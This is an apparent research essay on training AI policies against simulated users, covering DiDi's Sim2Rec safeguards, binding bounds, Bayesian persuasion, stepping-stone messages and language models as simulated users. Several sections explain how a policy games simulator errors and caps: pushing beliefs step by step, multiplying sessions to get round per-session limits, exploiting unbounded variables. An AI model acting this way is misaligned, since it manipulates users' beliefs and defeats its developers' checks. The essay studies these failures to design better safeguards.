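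Simulated users can match the average behavior of real users and still be too alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore groups users' behavior into clusters and compares how common each cluster is among real and simulated users.

A policy trained with a well-matched user model has no limit to push against, because the simulated users respond as people did in the data. But the policy can still lead conversations beyond what the data cover. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and running it for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to accumulate. They acknowledge that the assistant may then not learn to do things that help later in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question.

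### Four safeguards at DiDi

Chen, He and colleagues (2023) combined several of these methods in *Sim2Rec*. Each day, DiDi offers every driver a task and a bonus for completing it. The policy chooses the task and bonus, and its reward is the number of completed orders minus a charge for the cost. The researchers used Shang and colleagues' method to build 15 simulators, with different random seeds and data from different cities. For simulated tests, they trained policies on 12 simulators and held out the other three. They also added four safeguards.

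The first is an uncertainty penalty. If simulator *j* predicts the response μ*ⱼ* and the average prediction is μ̄, the penalty is

0.01 × average of ‖μ*ⱼ* − μ̄‖ over the simulators.

The policy therefore loses reward when the simulators disagree.

The researchers also limited each simulated run to five one-day steps, starting from a recorded situation. If a simulator had a 3% chance of going wrong each day, it would still be right 86% of the time after five days, but only 40% of the time after thirty. This limit is not a session cap, because the researchers did not assume that drivers quit after five days.

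A trend filter checks how each simulated driver responds to a change in the bonus. The researchers raised and lowered the recorded bonuses and looked at the predicted orders. They removed drivers for whom, in every simulator, a larger bonus led to fewer predicted orders or made no difference.

A range filter stops the policy from making offers unlike those a driver has already received. The range for each program setting runs from its lowest to its highest value over the driver's last 14 days. If the policy goes outside that range, the run ends and the policy receives *R*ₘᵢₙ / (1 − γ), which is equivalent to getting the worst possible reward forever. With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the worst daily reward, so the policy can't gain by ending a bad run early.

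The range filter allows the policy only a narrow range of offers for drivers whose offers barely changed in those two weeks. If DiDi later retrained the policy on records of the policy's own offers, the range could shrink but never grow, because every new offer would lie within the old range.

### An error that every simulator shared

Chen and colleagues tested what happened without some of the safeguards. The figures are changes from the policy that produced the original records.

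| Safeguards | Orders in training | Orders in a held-out simulator | Cost in training | Cost in a held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | +1.6% | +2.0% | +4.5% | +0.9% |
| No uncertainty penalty or five-step limit | +2.3% | +1.3% | −4.0% | −8.0% |
| No trend or range filter | +8.2% | +8.1% | −11.1% | −10.0% |

The policy trained without the two filters looks far better than the others. It appears to deliver 8.1% more orders at 10.0% lower cost, and its gain in orders was almost as large in a held-out simulator as in training. A developer who relied on the held-out simulator would have chosen this policy.

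The researchers attribute the gain to errors that the simulators share. When they sorted drivers into five groups by their simulated response to changes in the bonus, at least three groups responded in ways that contradict common sense. In one of these groups, the policy could get more orders by cutting the bonus. About 15% of drivers fell into the same implausible group in every simulator.

The uncertainty penalty can't detect an error that all the simulators share. Suppose three simulators wrongly predict that a larger bonus will change a driver's orders by −0.29, −0.30 and −0.31. Their average distance from the mean is about 0.007, so the penalty is almost zero. If they predict +0.1, +0.3 and +0.5 for another driver, the average distance is about 0.13 and the penalty is twenty times as large, although all three predictions have the right sign. The penalty for the first driver is far smaller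 than the error, so the MOPO guarantee doesn't apply.

Held-out simulators can still expose errors specific to one simulator. A policy trained by a standard method that ignored simulator error scored 0.450 in one held-out simulator and 0.027 in another. The policy with all four safeguards scored between 0.470 and 0.483 in all three simulators.

The drop from 8.1% to 2.0% shows how much of the apparent gain depended on what the filters removed. Real drivers might not complete 2.0% more orders, because the held-out simulator has the same errors. Chen and colleagues also removed both filters at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Part of the lost gain may have been real, from good offers outside the 14-day range. The case for the other two safeguards is weaker. Without them, the gain in orders was smaller in the held-out simulator than in training, but costs also fell further, so the policy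 was not clearly worse.

DiDi then used the *Sim2Rec* policy for a week with real drivers. It improved the average daily reward by 6.9%, compared with 0.1% for a baseline policy. The baseline used the same simulators and learning algorithm but lacked the component that infers how a particular driver and city behave and adapts to them. The live test therefore compared two training methods, not training with and without the filters.

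### Why the simulators agreed

User models can learn the wrong direction of an effect from accurate records. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a food-delivery platform where staff tended to raise couriers' allowances when couriers were scarce and lower them when there were plenty, so high allowances went with low supply in the records. A standard model fitted these records well but predicted that raising allowances would reduce supply. The best policy in that simulator would cancel all allowances. Training more models on the same records would not help, because they would probably learn the same false relationship and their predictions would agree.

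Ratings data have a similar problem. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues) describes a music dataset in which 24.6% of ordinary ratings were the highest possible, compared with only 2.6% when users rated randomly chosen songs. A user model that matched the ordinary ratings perfectly would rate most songs far too highly. One correction is to give more weight to the kinds of ratings that are underrepresented. A developer can do the same with past actions, but only if the old policy tried enough alternatives. In synthetic tests by Chen, Yu and colleagues, this kind of reweighting worked when the old policy's choices were moderately random and failed when they were only slightly random.

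Their own method looks for situations in which other policies would expose the model's errors, and gives those more weight in training. The corrected model predicted that supply would rise with allowances, and data from randomized trials supported its predictions. In live tests in six cities, a policy based on the model improved supply by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points.

Randomizing bonuses for a small group of people is the most direct way to learn the direction of their response. Shi and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale when they ran a random search policy on Taobao, then built their simulator from about 400 million of the resulting records.

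### Size and direction

Most plausibility bounds limit the size of a response. If a bonus changes by Δ*B* and a driver's orders change by Δ*y*, such a bound has the form |Δ*y*| ≤ *L*|Δ*B*|. The trend filter instead requires Δ*y* and Δ*B* to have the same sign.

A response can be small and still have the wrong sign. Suppose a driver completes 10 orders a day with a $20 bonus, and the simulator predicts 10.1 orders with an $18 bonus. That 1% change would pass almost any limit on size. The policy saves $2 and gains a tenth of an order, so it keeps cutting the bonus until another limit stops it. Tightening the limit on size doesn't help, because even if the limit were zero and the driver never responded to bonuses, cutting the bonus would still save money. A limit on direction alone would allow a prediction that an extra $2 makes the driver complete 30 orders, because the sign is right.

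Setting limits on direction also requires knowing which way people respond. Chen and colleagues give the general example that demand falls when prices rise, which is usually safe to assume. The effect of bonuses is less certain, because a driver who works until reaching a fixed daily income might stop earlier with a larger bonus. Some real drivers probably ignore bonuses too, but the filter removes simulated drivers who do, so the policy cannot learn that it can save money on them. The filter is lenient in one respect, since it keeps a driver in the training data even if the response has the wrong sign in eleven of twelve simulators.

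The right direction for a change in interest can reverse during a session, since someone may want more cat videos after the first few but fewer after the twentieth. The simulated viewer in the cat-video example always wants more, and capping the size of each step did little to change that. Requiring interest to fall after a certain number of similar videos in a row would remove the all-cat feed's advantage, but the developer would need data on when real viewers start to lose interest.

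## What an optimizing policy does at a limit

Capping the size of each step barely lowered the all-cat feed's score, because the simulated viewer still ended up watching almost every clip. This tends to happen when a cap slows the growth of a quantity but reward keeps rising with it. The policy then moves the user as fast as the cap allows. How much of the exploit remains depends mainly on the number of sessions and whether the user drifts back between sessions.

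### Why the best policy goes to the edge

Suppose an assistant talks to the same simulated user over repeated sessions. It can raise the user's belief *b* by at most δ per session, and its reward in each session equals *b*. If a plan raises the belief by less than it could in some session, pushing slightly harder makes the belief higher in that session and no lower in any later one, so the total reward rises. The best plan therefore raises the belief as much as possible in every session.

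The cap is then a *binding bound*, meaning the policy reaches it and would score higher if the developer loosened it. Its *shadow price* is how much the score rises per small unit of loosening. A bound the policy never reaches is slack, and its shadow price is zero.

Control engineers use the term *bang-bang control* for a rule that always picks one extreme of the allowed range or the other. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, describe when such a rule is optimal. Let the action *a* lie between −1 and 1, and let its effect on the system be proportional to *a*. At each moment the best action maximizes

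*k* × *a* − (cost of *a*),

where *k* is the value of one more unit of action, counting all its later effects. If actions are free, this is a straight line in *a*, so the maximum is at 1 or −1 unless *k* is exactly zero. If the cost equals the size of *a*, the best action is 0 while *k* is between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise. If the cost is *a*², the best action is *k*/2, and it reaches the edge only when *k* is at least 2 in size.

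A soft bound that penalizes each unit of excess at a fixed rate therefore tends to work completely or not at all. In the earlier ten-step example, the rate had to be above 4/3 for the bound to work. A penalty proportional to the square of the step gives intermediate results, but its coefficient has to suit the number of sessions. In a run of 100 sessions, a unit of belief gained in the first session earns 100 points if nothing stops the belief from rising. If the penalty is 1,000 times the squared step, the best first step is 100/2,000, or 0.05. With 1,000 sessions and the same penalty, the best first step would be 0.5.

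Seyde and colleagues also tested four learning algorithms of the time on simulated robots. These algorithms normally choose from the whole range of motor commands. When restricted to the two extremes of each command, they performed about as well on most tasks. The unrestricted policies had already mostly used the extremes. In a task that penalized force, a policy balancing a pole on a cart used full force to swing the pole up, then almost none to keep it upright. Penalties on large actions made movements gentler, but when rewards were rare, the penalized policies often learned to do almost nothing and never found the reward. Similarly, heavily penalizing belief change might produce an assistant that never learns to persuade anyone, even with good arguments.

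Models of opinion, which are closer to conversation than motor commands are, give similar results. *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks* (2024) looks for the best way to bring a group to a target opinion, and its search converged on extreme settings even though intermediate ones were allowed. Kozitsin (2022), in *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models*, studied a campaigner who controls a fixed number of bots and decides which opinions they spread. Except when there are ties, the best plan at any moment is for every bot to spread the same opinion, because the bots' effect is proportional to their number.

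### One hundred sessions under a cap

Suppose the belief starts at 0.2 and can't go above 0.8. Without any influence, 100 sessions earn 20 points. With no limit on how much the belief can change per session, the policy would raise it to 0.8 in the first session and earn 80.

| Cap per session | Sessions needed to reach 0.8 | Total reward | Gain over no influence | Shadow price per 0.001 of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
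| 0.05 | 12 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 71.3 | 51.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 62.3 | 42.3 | 1.8 |

A cap of 0.01 is five times tighter than a cap of 0.05 but leaves about 75% of the gain. As long as the belief reaches 0.8 before the sessions run out, the gain is

60.3 − 0.18/δ.

The cap affects only the second term, which is the reward lost while the belief is still rising. To halve the gain of 60 that the policy would get without a cap, the developer would have to set δ at about 0.006, a hundredth of the whole shift. With 1,000 sessions instead of 100, the gain under a cap of 0.01 would be almost 98% of the gain under a cap of 0.05. If the policy earned reward only for the belief after the last session, all three caps would give the same score.

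Over 10 sessions the belief never gets near 0.8, and the gain is 55δ. The gain is therefore proportional to the cap: 2.75 points with a cap of 0.05 and 0.55 with a cap of 0.01.

A limit on the total shift also reduces the policy's gain roughly in proportion, over any number of sessions. If the belief could rise by only 0.12 instead of 0.6, a policy with a cap of 0.05 per session would gain about 11.9 points over 100 sessions, or 21% of what it gained before. The value chosen for the limit would still be mostly guesswork.

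### When beliefs drift back

A developer can get a limit on the total indirectly if people drift back toward their old views. Let *s* be the current shift. Before each session a share λ of it disappears, and then the policy adds δ:

*s* ← (1 − λ)*s* + δ.

The shift stops growing when the loss λ*s* equals the push δ, so the lasting shift is δ/λ. With λ = 0.1, caps of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 give lasting shifts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Over 100 sessions, the gains are 45.5, 18.2 and 9.1 points. The gain under the tightest cap is now 20% of the gain under the loosest, compared with 75% when beliefs stayed where the policy had put them.

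This works only if the drift is fast enough for the size of the cap. In the example, δ/λ has to be less than 0.6, or the belief reaches 0.8 anyway. The political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggested a slow drift of about 3% a day. With one session a day, a cap of 0.01 would then give a lasting shift of about 0.33. A cap of 0.05 would give 1.66, which exceeds the 0.6 limit, so the belief would reach 0.8 in 15 sessions instead of the 12 it would take without drift. The 3% estimate comes from one follow-up after one conversation, and a belief that someone has heard defended every day for weeks may fade more slowly.

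The lasting shift also depends on how often people come back, because they forget at the same rate over time however many sessions they have. Five sessions a day with a cap of 0.01 per session push the belief about as far as one session a day with a cap of 0.05.

Drift protects the user only if something limits the push. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) describes users who keep some attachment to their initial opinions, and a recommender that always shows content matching the average opinion. Opinions in that model settle down. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, also anchor users to their inner beliefs, but their recommender chooses content to maximize engagement minus penalties, and the content can be as extreme as the formula favors. For one user and one topic, with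 opinion *x* and content *u* measured from a neutral point, the recommender minimizes

−*wxu* + *qx*² + *ru*².

The first term is the reward for content that agrees with the user, the second penalizes extreme opinions and the third penalizes extreme content. For a given opinion *x*, the content that minimizes the total is *u* = *wx*/(2*r*), which leaves a cost of (*q* − *w*²/(4*r*))*x*². With *q* = 3, *r* = 1 and *w* = 3, the cost rises as the user's opinion becomes more extreme. With *w* = 4 the cost is −*x*², so it falls instead. Doubling the weight on engagement, *w*, quadruples the  penalty on extreme opinions, *q*, needed to prevent this. Mariano and Frasca prove that when the coefficient of *x*² is negative, the policy can push opinions up without limit or have no best recommendation at all, even though every user is anchored.

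### A rational judge at the threshold

So far the reward has been the user's belief itself. A policy could not raise that reward on average with a perfectly rational user, whose expected belief stays at 0.2 whatever evidence the assistant arranges to provide. But many systems earn their reward from a decision, such as a purchase, that the user makes once a belief is strong enough. A policy can raise that reward on average even with a perfectly rational user.

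Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if that probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but has to report the full result. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt with probability

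0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and half of those defendants are guilty. The judge's belief is then exactly 0.5, so she convicts in 60% of cases, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No investigation can do better. If the judge convicts with probability *c*, and only when her belief is at least 0.5, her average belief is at least 0.5*c*. That average has to equal 0.3, so *c* is at most 0.6. The best investigation leaves her belief at exactly 0.5 when she convicts, because the average is fixed and a higher belief would allow fewer convictions.

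Capping how far each report can move the judge's belief does not change this result. Suppose the cap is 0.05. The prosecutor orders a series of weak tests, each of which raises or lowers the belief by 0.05 with equal probability, and stops when it reaches 0 or 0.5. Starting from 0.3, the belief reaches 0.5 first with probability 0.6, as before. The series takes 24 tests on average, or 600 with a cap of 0.01. The judge passes the belief-movement test throughout. Only a limit on the number of reports would constrain the prosecutor.

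A policy that stops exactly at a threshold also has no margin for error. If real judges convict at 0.51 and the simulated judge convicts at 0.50, the prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. Varying the threshold across simulated judges helps. If thresholds are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, an investigation that raises beliefs to 0.5 persuades only half of the judges who see an incriminating result, so the conviction rate is 30%. The best investigation raises beliefs to 0.6, where every judge convicts, and the rate is 50%. The policy still stops at a limit, the top of the range, but if the range is realistic, this is much safer than stopping at a single guessed threshold.

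Kamenica and Gentzkow also show when this kind of persuasion fails. If the sender's payoff is a concave function of the belief, the sender does best by providing no information. If the payoff is linear, providing information doesn't change the sender's average payoff. Developers can therefore remove this exploit by basing the reward on the simulated user's belief instead of its decision, provided that the user updates rationally.

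### Choosing among a thousand errors

A policy can also reach a bound because of random errors in the user model. Suppose a policy has 1,000 actions that are all equally good, and the user model's estimate for each is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. In Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, the average overestimate is the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for that maximum with *n* draws:

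(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

If estimation errors are independent and follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the largest error among 1,000 actions averages about 3.24 standard deviations, and among a million it averages about 4.87. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pass over accurately estimated actions. Among ten equally good actions, one with a perfect estimate is chosen only if the other nine are all underestimated, which happens once in 512 times.

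Noise in the rewards can cause the same problem during training, even if the simulator is right on average. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a policy can stop and earn 0, or continue to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but if the policy tries ten of those actions once each, the highest reward it sees will be about 1.4 on average.

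Clipping every estimate at 2 reduces the overestimate from 3.24 to about 2. About 23 of the 1,000 actions have errors above 2, so they tie at the bound and the policy can't choose between them. If one action really is better than the rest by 1, the policy picks it about 1.7% of the time without the clip but only about 0.7% with it, because clipping removes any information in the differences between the highest estimates. Discarding every action with an estimate above 2 hardly helps either, since the best remaining estimate is typically about 1.98 too high.

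A better remedy is to pull all estimates toward the average in proportion to how unreliable they are. If the actions' true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between actions. The best of 1,000 then looks 4.58 better than average but is actually about 2.29 better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses this correction in studying language models that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score well. It also shows why keeping only apparent improvements makes things worse. A change whose true effect is −1, measured with an error of standard deviation 1, looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53, so the harmful change appears to add about half a point.

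The calculations above assume that errors are equally large everywhere, but errors are usually larger where data are scarce, and bounds are often in such places. Little of the recorded behavior lies near a cap at the 99th percentile, so a binding bound 
puts the policy in the part of the range where the user model has the least data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case. The model is accurate and well calibrated on its data, the past treatments were random, and the analyst evaluates the decision on separate data. The model still recommends an extreme treatment with a large predicted benefit and no real benefit.

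### How a gain gets around a limit

Policies rewarded for results over a long period can make up for a per-session cap on belief change by bringing users back more often. Suppose reward depends on the belief at the end of each of 100 days. With one session a day and a cap of 0.01, the gain is 42.3. If the policy gets the user to return five times a day, the belief can move by 0.05 a day and the gain rises to 56.7, the same as with one daily session and a cap of 0.05. Each session still looks normal on its own. A daily cap would prevent this, at least if the simulator models return visits.

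If the user ignores or discounts distant opinions, the policy can use *stepping-stone messages*. Hegselmann and colleagues prove how little protection the user's range provides when the speaker has plenty of time. Suppose *n* people listen only to opinions within a distance ε of their own. If their starting opinions and the target are at least ε from the ends of the scale, a speaker can bring everyone to the target within

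(2*n* + 1)/ε + 2

rounds. The proof places messages exactly at the edge of what the person furthest behind will accept. For one person with ε = 0.1 the formula gives 32 rounds, and with ε = 0.05 it gives 62. Halving the range roughly doubles the time but hardly changes which opinions the speaker can reach. Real campaigns can be much faster than this guarantee. In the researchers' main test case, 11 people start evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the target is a band around the middle. The speaker can have at most 4 people in the band after two rounds and 6 after five, but all 11 after ten.

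Kozitsin found a stepped plan in a model with five positions, from −2 to 2, where distant messages persuade less but still have some effect. A message one position away changes someone's mind with probability 0.10, and a message four positions away with probability 0.04. When everyone started at 2 and the campaigner wanted them at −2, the best plan the search found was to argue for 0 until step 19, for −1 until step 37 and then for −2. It skipped position 1 because, by the printed probabilities, a message two positions away moves people 0.10 positions on average, as much as a message one position away. The search did not converge, so a better plan may exist. When people started evenly spread over the five positions, arguing for −2 from the beginning worked slightly better than a stepped plan. An assistant talking to one person who strongly disagrees is closer to the first case.

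A policy can also move its effort to a variable that the developer left unbounded. Suppose a shopping simulator limits how fast interests change but not how much the user trusts the assistant, and trust multiplies the chance of a purchase. Once interests are changing as fast as the simulator allows, the policy can still collect more reward by raising trust. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a similar problem with objectives. Its example is a content recommender that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention. The paper proves that if the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality and the optimization converges, diversity and well-being end at their lowest possible values. Suppose all four start at 5 and the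 lowest possible value is 0. At the optimum, the two rewarded quantities are about 7.1 each, so their sum has risen from 10 to 14.1 while the total of all four has fallen from 20 to 14.1.

The theorem is about quantities missing from the reward, while a plausibility bound applies to quantities in the user model. In both cases, the optimizer exploits whatever is left unconstrained. Adding bounds one at a time therefore tends to be slow, because each new bound pushes the optimizer toward the next unbounded variable.

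### When a limit leaves nothing to displace

A slack bound rules nothing out, and the policy gains no reward by working around it. The bound may start to bind when something else changes, as SlateQ's 200-unit budget might with a much larger catalogue of good documents.

The developer can also remove a faulty response instead of shrinking it. The trend filter at DiDi removed drivers who appeared to work more when their bonus fell, so no small version of that response remained for the policy to repeat. In the persuasive assistant example, a bare assertion would have no effect on the simulated user. A hundred assertions would then also have no effect, while a cap of 0.01 on each would let them add up to the whole shift. Removing a response requires the developer to know which response is wrong and to recognize every form of it. If a vaguely worded statistic still moves the belief by 0.01, the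 policy will use such statistics instead.

Reversion and short horizons work by stopping small steps from adding up. In the example, a cap of 0.01 limits the gain in proportion to the cap if fewer than 60 sessions are available, or if at least 1.7% of the shift disappears between sessions. With a cap of 0.05, the figures are 12 sessions and 8.3%. Neither condition reduces the policy's incentive to push. A policy trained on runs of ten sessions still learns to raise the belief by the maximum in each one, and its score looks harmless because the simulation stops early. If the developer then gives it to people who come back for a hundred sessions, and their beliefs respond as the simulated ones did, it may keep raising them.

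## Language models as simulated users

All the limits described so far act on a number that the simulator stores, such as a belief *b* that it can clip or pull back. A simulator that uses a language model as the user has no such number unless the developer adds one.

To simulate a user, a developer writes a prompt that describes a person, typically by age, occupation, personality and opinions, and tells the model to answer as that person would. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts to measure belief change. The first asks the model to rate a statement from 0 to 4 and give a reason. The second repeats that rating and reason, adds other people's ratings and reasons, and asks for a new rating. The belief change is the difference between the two ratings.

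These prompts don't set a rate of change. The second rating depends on the model's training, the persona, the wording of the question and the rest of the conversation. A developer can reword the prompt but can't know in advance how much more or less the ratings will then move.

Clipping a simulated user's belief rating after a message changes only the recorded value. If the belief jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 after one message and the simulator stores 0.25, the message is still in the text the model reads before its next reply, so the model may keep writing like someone at 0.9. A belief can also change without showing up in the replies. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measured the beliefs of simulated people with a seven-option question, weighting each option by the probability the model gave it. The simulated people rarely stated the shifts detected this way, so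 a limit on what they write would miss much of the change.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses these hidden shifts in belief to reward a persuader during training. After each turn, it measures how much the simulated person's belief has changed, also from the model's internal probabilities.

### One simulation for each of 391 people

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated belief changes with real ones, person by person. The 391 participants were representative of the UK population in gender, age and ethnicity. Each participant rated statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For each topic, they then read three comments from the Reddit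 forum r/changemyview, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

Six language models then simulated every participant. Each prompt contained the participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real starting stance, along with the same three comments.

| Model | Average error per person, in scale points | Average human stance minus simulated stance |
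|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Only Llama's stances were detectably biased in one direction. GPT-5 Mini had almost no bias because its errors canceled out, but it still missed each person's stance by an average of 0.82 points. For comparison, a simulator that never changed anyone's stance would have an average error equal to the average amount people changed theirs.

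Errors also canceled out across topics and wordings. A random half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. People's support for basic income fell by about the same amount with either wording (0.43 and 0.36 points). Among users simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, it fell by 0.54 points when the statement favored basic income and by 0.05 when the statement opposed it. A policy that controls how a question is phrased could exploit this sensitivity to wording.

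People usually kept their stance, but when they changed it, the change was often large. All six models changed stances more often and in smaller steps. Their average change was slightly larger than people's, but the size of the changes varied less. The models also produced too many neutral stances and, with few exceptions, too few extreme ones.

None of the models could predict which comments a person would find convincing. The correlation between human and simulated rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is partly because people disagreed a lot, which makes any one person's ranking hard to predict. Each model, by contrast, tended to rank the same comments highly whatever persona it was given. A policy trained on such users could learn one style of argument that works on all of them, though no style would work that well on real people.

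Removing the demographic details, the personality scores or both made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way. Removing the starting stance had a much larger effect. When the models had to infer it from the rest of the persona, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their final stances differed clearly from people's. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a simulated person who starts with the wrong stance will tend to end with the wrong one even if the change itself is realistic.

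Pohl and colleagues infer that longer simulations risk *simulation drift*. After the first round, each starting stance is the model's own output, so the simulation gradually moves away from the human starting points that its accuracy depends on. Their experiment had only one round, so it doesn't show how fast this happens. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* gives some idea of where beliefs might drift. In its ten-round simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, when two persuaders argued opposite sides, average beliefs ended fairly close to the opinion the model gave without a persona or a conversation to read.

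### Conformity and the wrong cues

Proma and colleagues compared 12 openly available models with 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other participants' ratings and reasons, and had a chance to revise their own. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. The models changed their ratings more than people did and conformed more. The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between a rating's distance from the others' average and the change in that rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B.

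The measure probably exaggerates conformity somewhat. Both quantities subtract the starting rating, so random error in that rating produces a positive correlation even if nobody influences anyone. This bias affects results for people too, but the researchers ran the models at a high temperature of 1.2, which adds randomness.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on real discussions from r/changemyview, where posters mark replies that changed their view. The dataset contained 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one marked and one not. Each model played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best and GPT-4o mini worst. The others were DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two Qwen2.5 models.

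Models and people both tended to favor long replies and replies with links. But people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new vocabulary, while models favored replies with wording close to the original post's. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on models. Purely emotional replies, which made up only 1% of the total, persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. An assistant trained on these simulated users might learn to echo the user's words, which would work less well on real people.

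When it played the author, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, judging by its errors. Chen and colleagues then asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the author had changed their view. All eight accepted fewer replies, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell to about 20%. Its error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%. The new prompt made the simulated user harder to persuade but no better at recognizing persuasive replies.

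### Why the studies differ

Differences in design may explain why the simulated users changed little in Pohl and colleagues' study and a lot in Proma and colleagues'. Pohl and colleagues gave the models each person's real stance and, in most cases, comments that argued both ways, which probably kept the net change small. Proma and colleagues' models started from their own first ratings and then saw other people's ratings as numbers, which they could copy. Their prompt also asked for a short reason "explaining your update", which implies that the rating should change. Pohl and colleagues suspect that their own prompt had a similar effect, since models trained to follow instructions tend to act when a prompt mentions an action, but they didn't test this.

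A yes-or-no answer, as in Chen and colleagues' study, cannot show small shifts. A simulated user who moves slightly after every reply could count as very persuadable or very stubborn, depending on how much change is enough for a "yes". The observer prompt may have raised that threshold. The researchers also chose the replies so that exactly half had succeeded. An acceptance rate of 50% would therefore match their data but not necessarily ordinary life. The models had no information about the author except the post.

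GPT-5.5 is the newest model in these three comparisons, but developers already use newer ones as simulated users. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, and *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) uses Qwen 3.8-27B. Newer models may match individuals better. In extra tests by Pohl and colleagues, larger models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families generally had smaller errors, with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reaching 0.69. However, increasing size did not reliably remove directional bias, and further training after the initial stage did not consistently improve results in the OLMo 3 family. The human data are public, so developers can run the same test on any new model before using it.

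### What a cap would cut off

An invented example shows how capping each change would affect a language model that changes its position too often and by too little. The human column has the same standard deviation that Pohl and colleagues found for the size of people's changes, 0.87.

| Change after one message | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| 1 point | 15% | 45% |
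| 2 points | 10% | 5% |
| 3 points | 5% | 0% |
| Average change | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A cap of one point lowers the language model's average change from 0.55 to 0.50. If a user model matched people perfectly, the same cap would lower its average from 0.50 to 0.30. The cap therefore corrects little of the language model's error and would distort an accurate user model much more. If every change is in the direction the policy favors, the capped language model still crosses the whole scale, from −2 to 2, in about eight messages.

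The developer could instead limit how often the user's stance changes. If the simulator blocks 40% of the changes at random, the stance changes after 30% of messages, as it does for people. But the average change falls to 0.33, because the large changes are still missing. Random blocking also treats good and bad arguments alike, so a policy can get around it by sending more messages.

A limit on total drift would stop the small shifts from adding up, but the right limit varies a lot between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people debate GPT-5 and report their belief after each message. In 84 four-turn debates about whether social media are making people stupid, 44 people shifted by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 shifted by an average of 0.44, mostly early on, and then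 drifted partway back. A single limit of 0.2 would be far too loose for the first group and too tight for the second, so each simulated user would need its own limit, as with session length.

A third option is to compare the whole distribution of changes. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the entries of one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. In the example it is 0.35 points, although the averages differ by only 0.05. To remove the gap, the developer could rank the simulated changes by size and replace each one with the human change of the same rank. The largest 5% would then become changes of three points. This corrects the sizes of the changes but not which messages cause them. If the model responds most strongly to the wrong messages, the correction increases the policy's reward for sending them.

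### Prompting the user to resist

Some developers write resistance to belief change into the prompt. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) tells the simulated user that beliefs and values change "slowly and only with genuine justification", while emotions respond to the current turn. This is a soft, verbal bound. The prompt doesn't quantify "slowly" or "genuine", so the developer has to measure how much the simulated user's views change and reword the prompt until the result looks right. Gemini's results with the observer prompt showed that a more resistant user is not necessarily more accurate.

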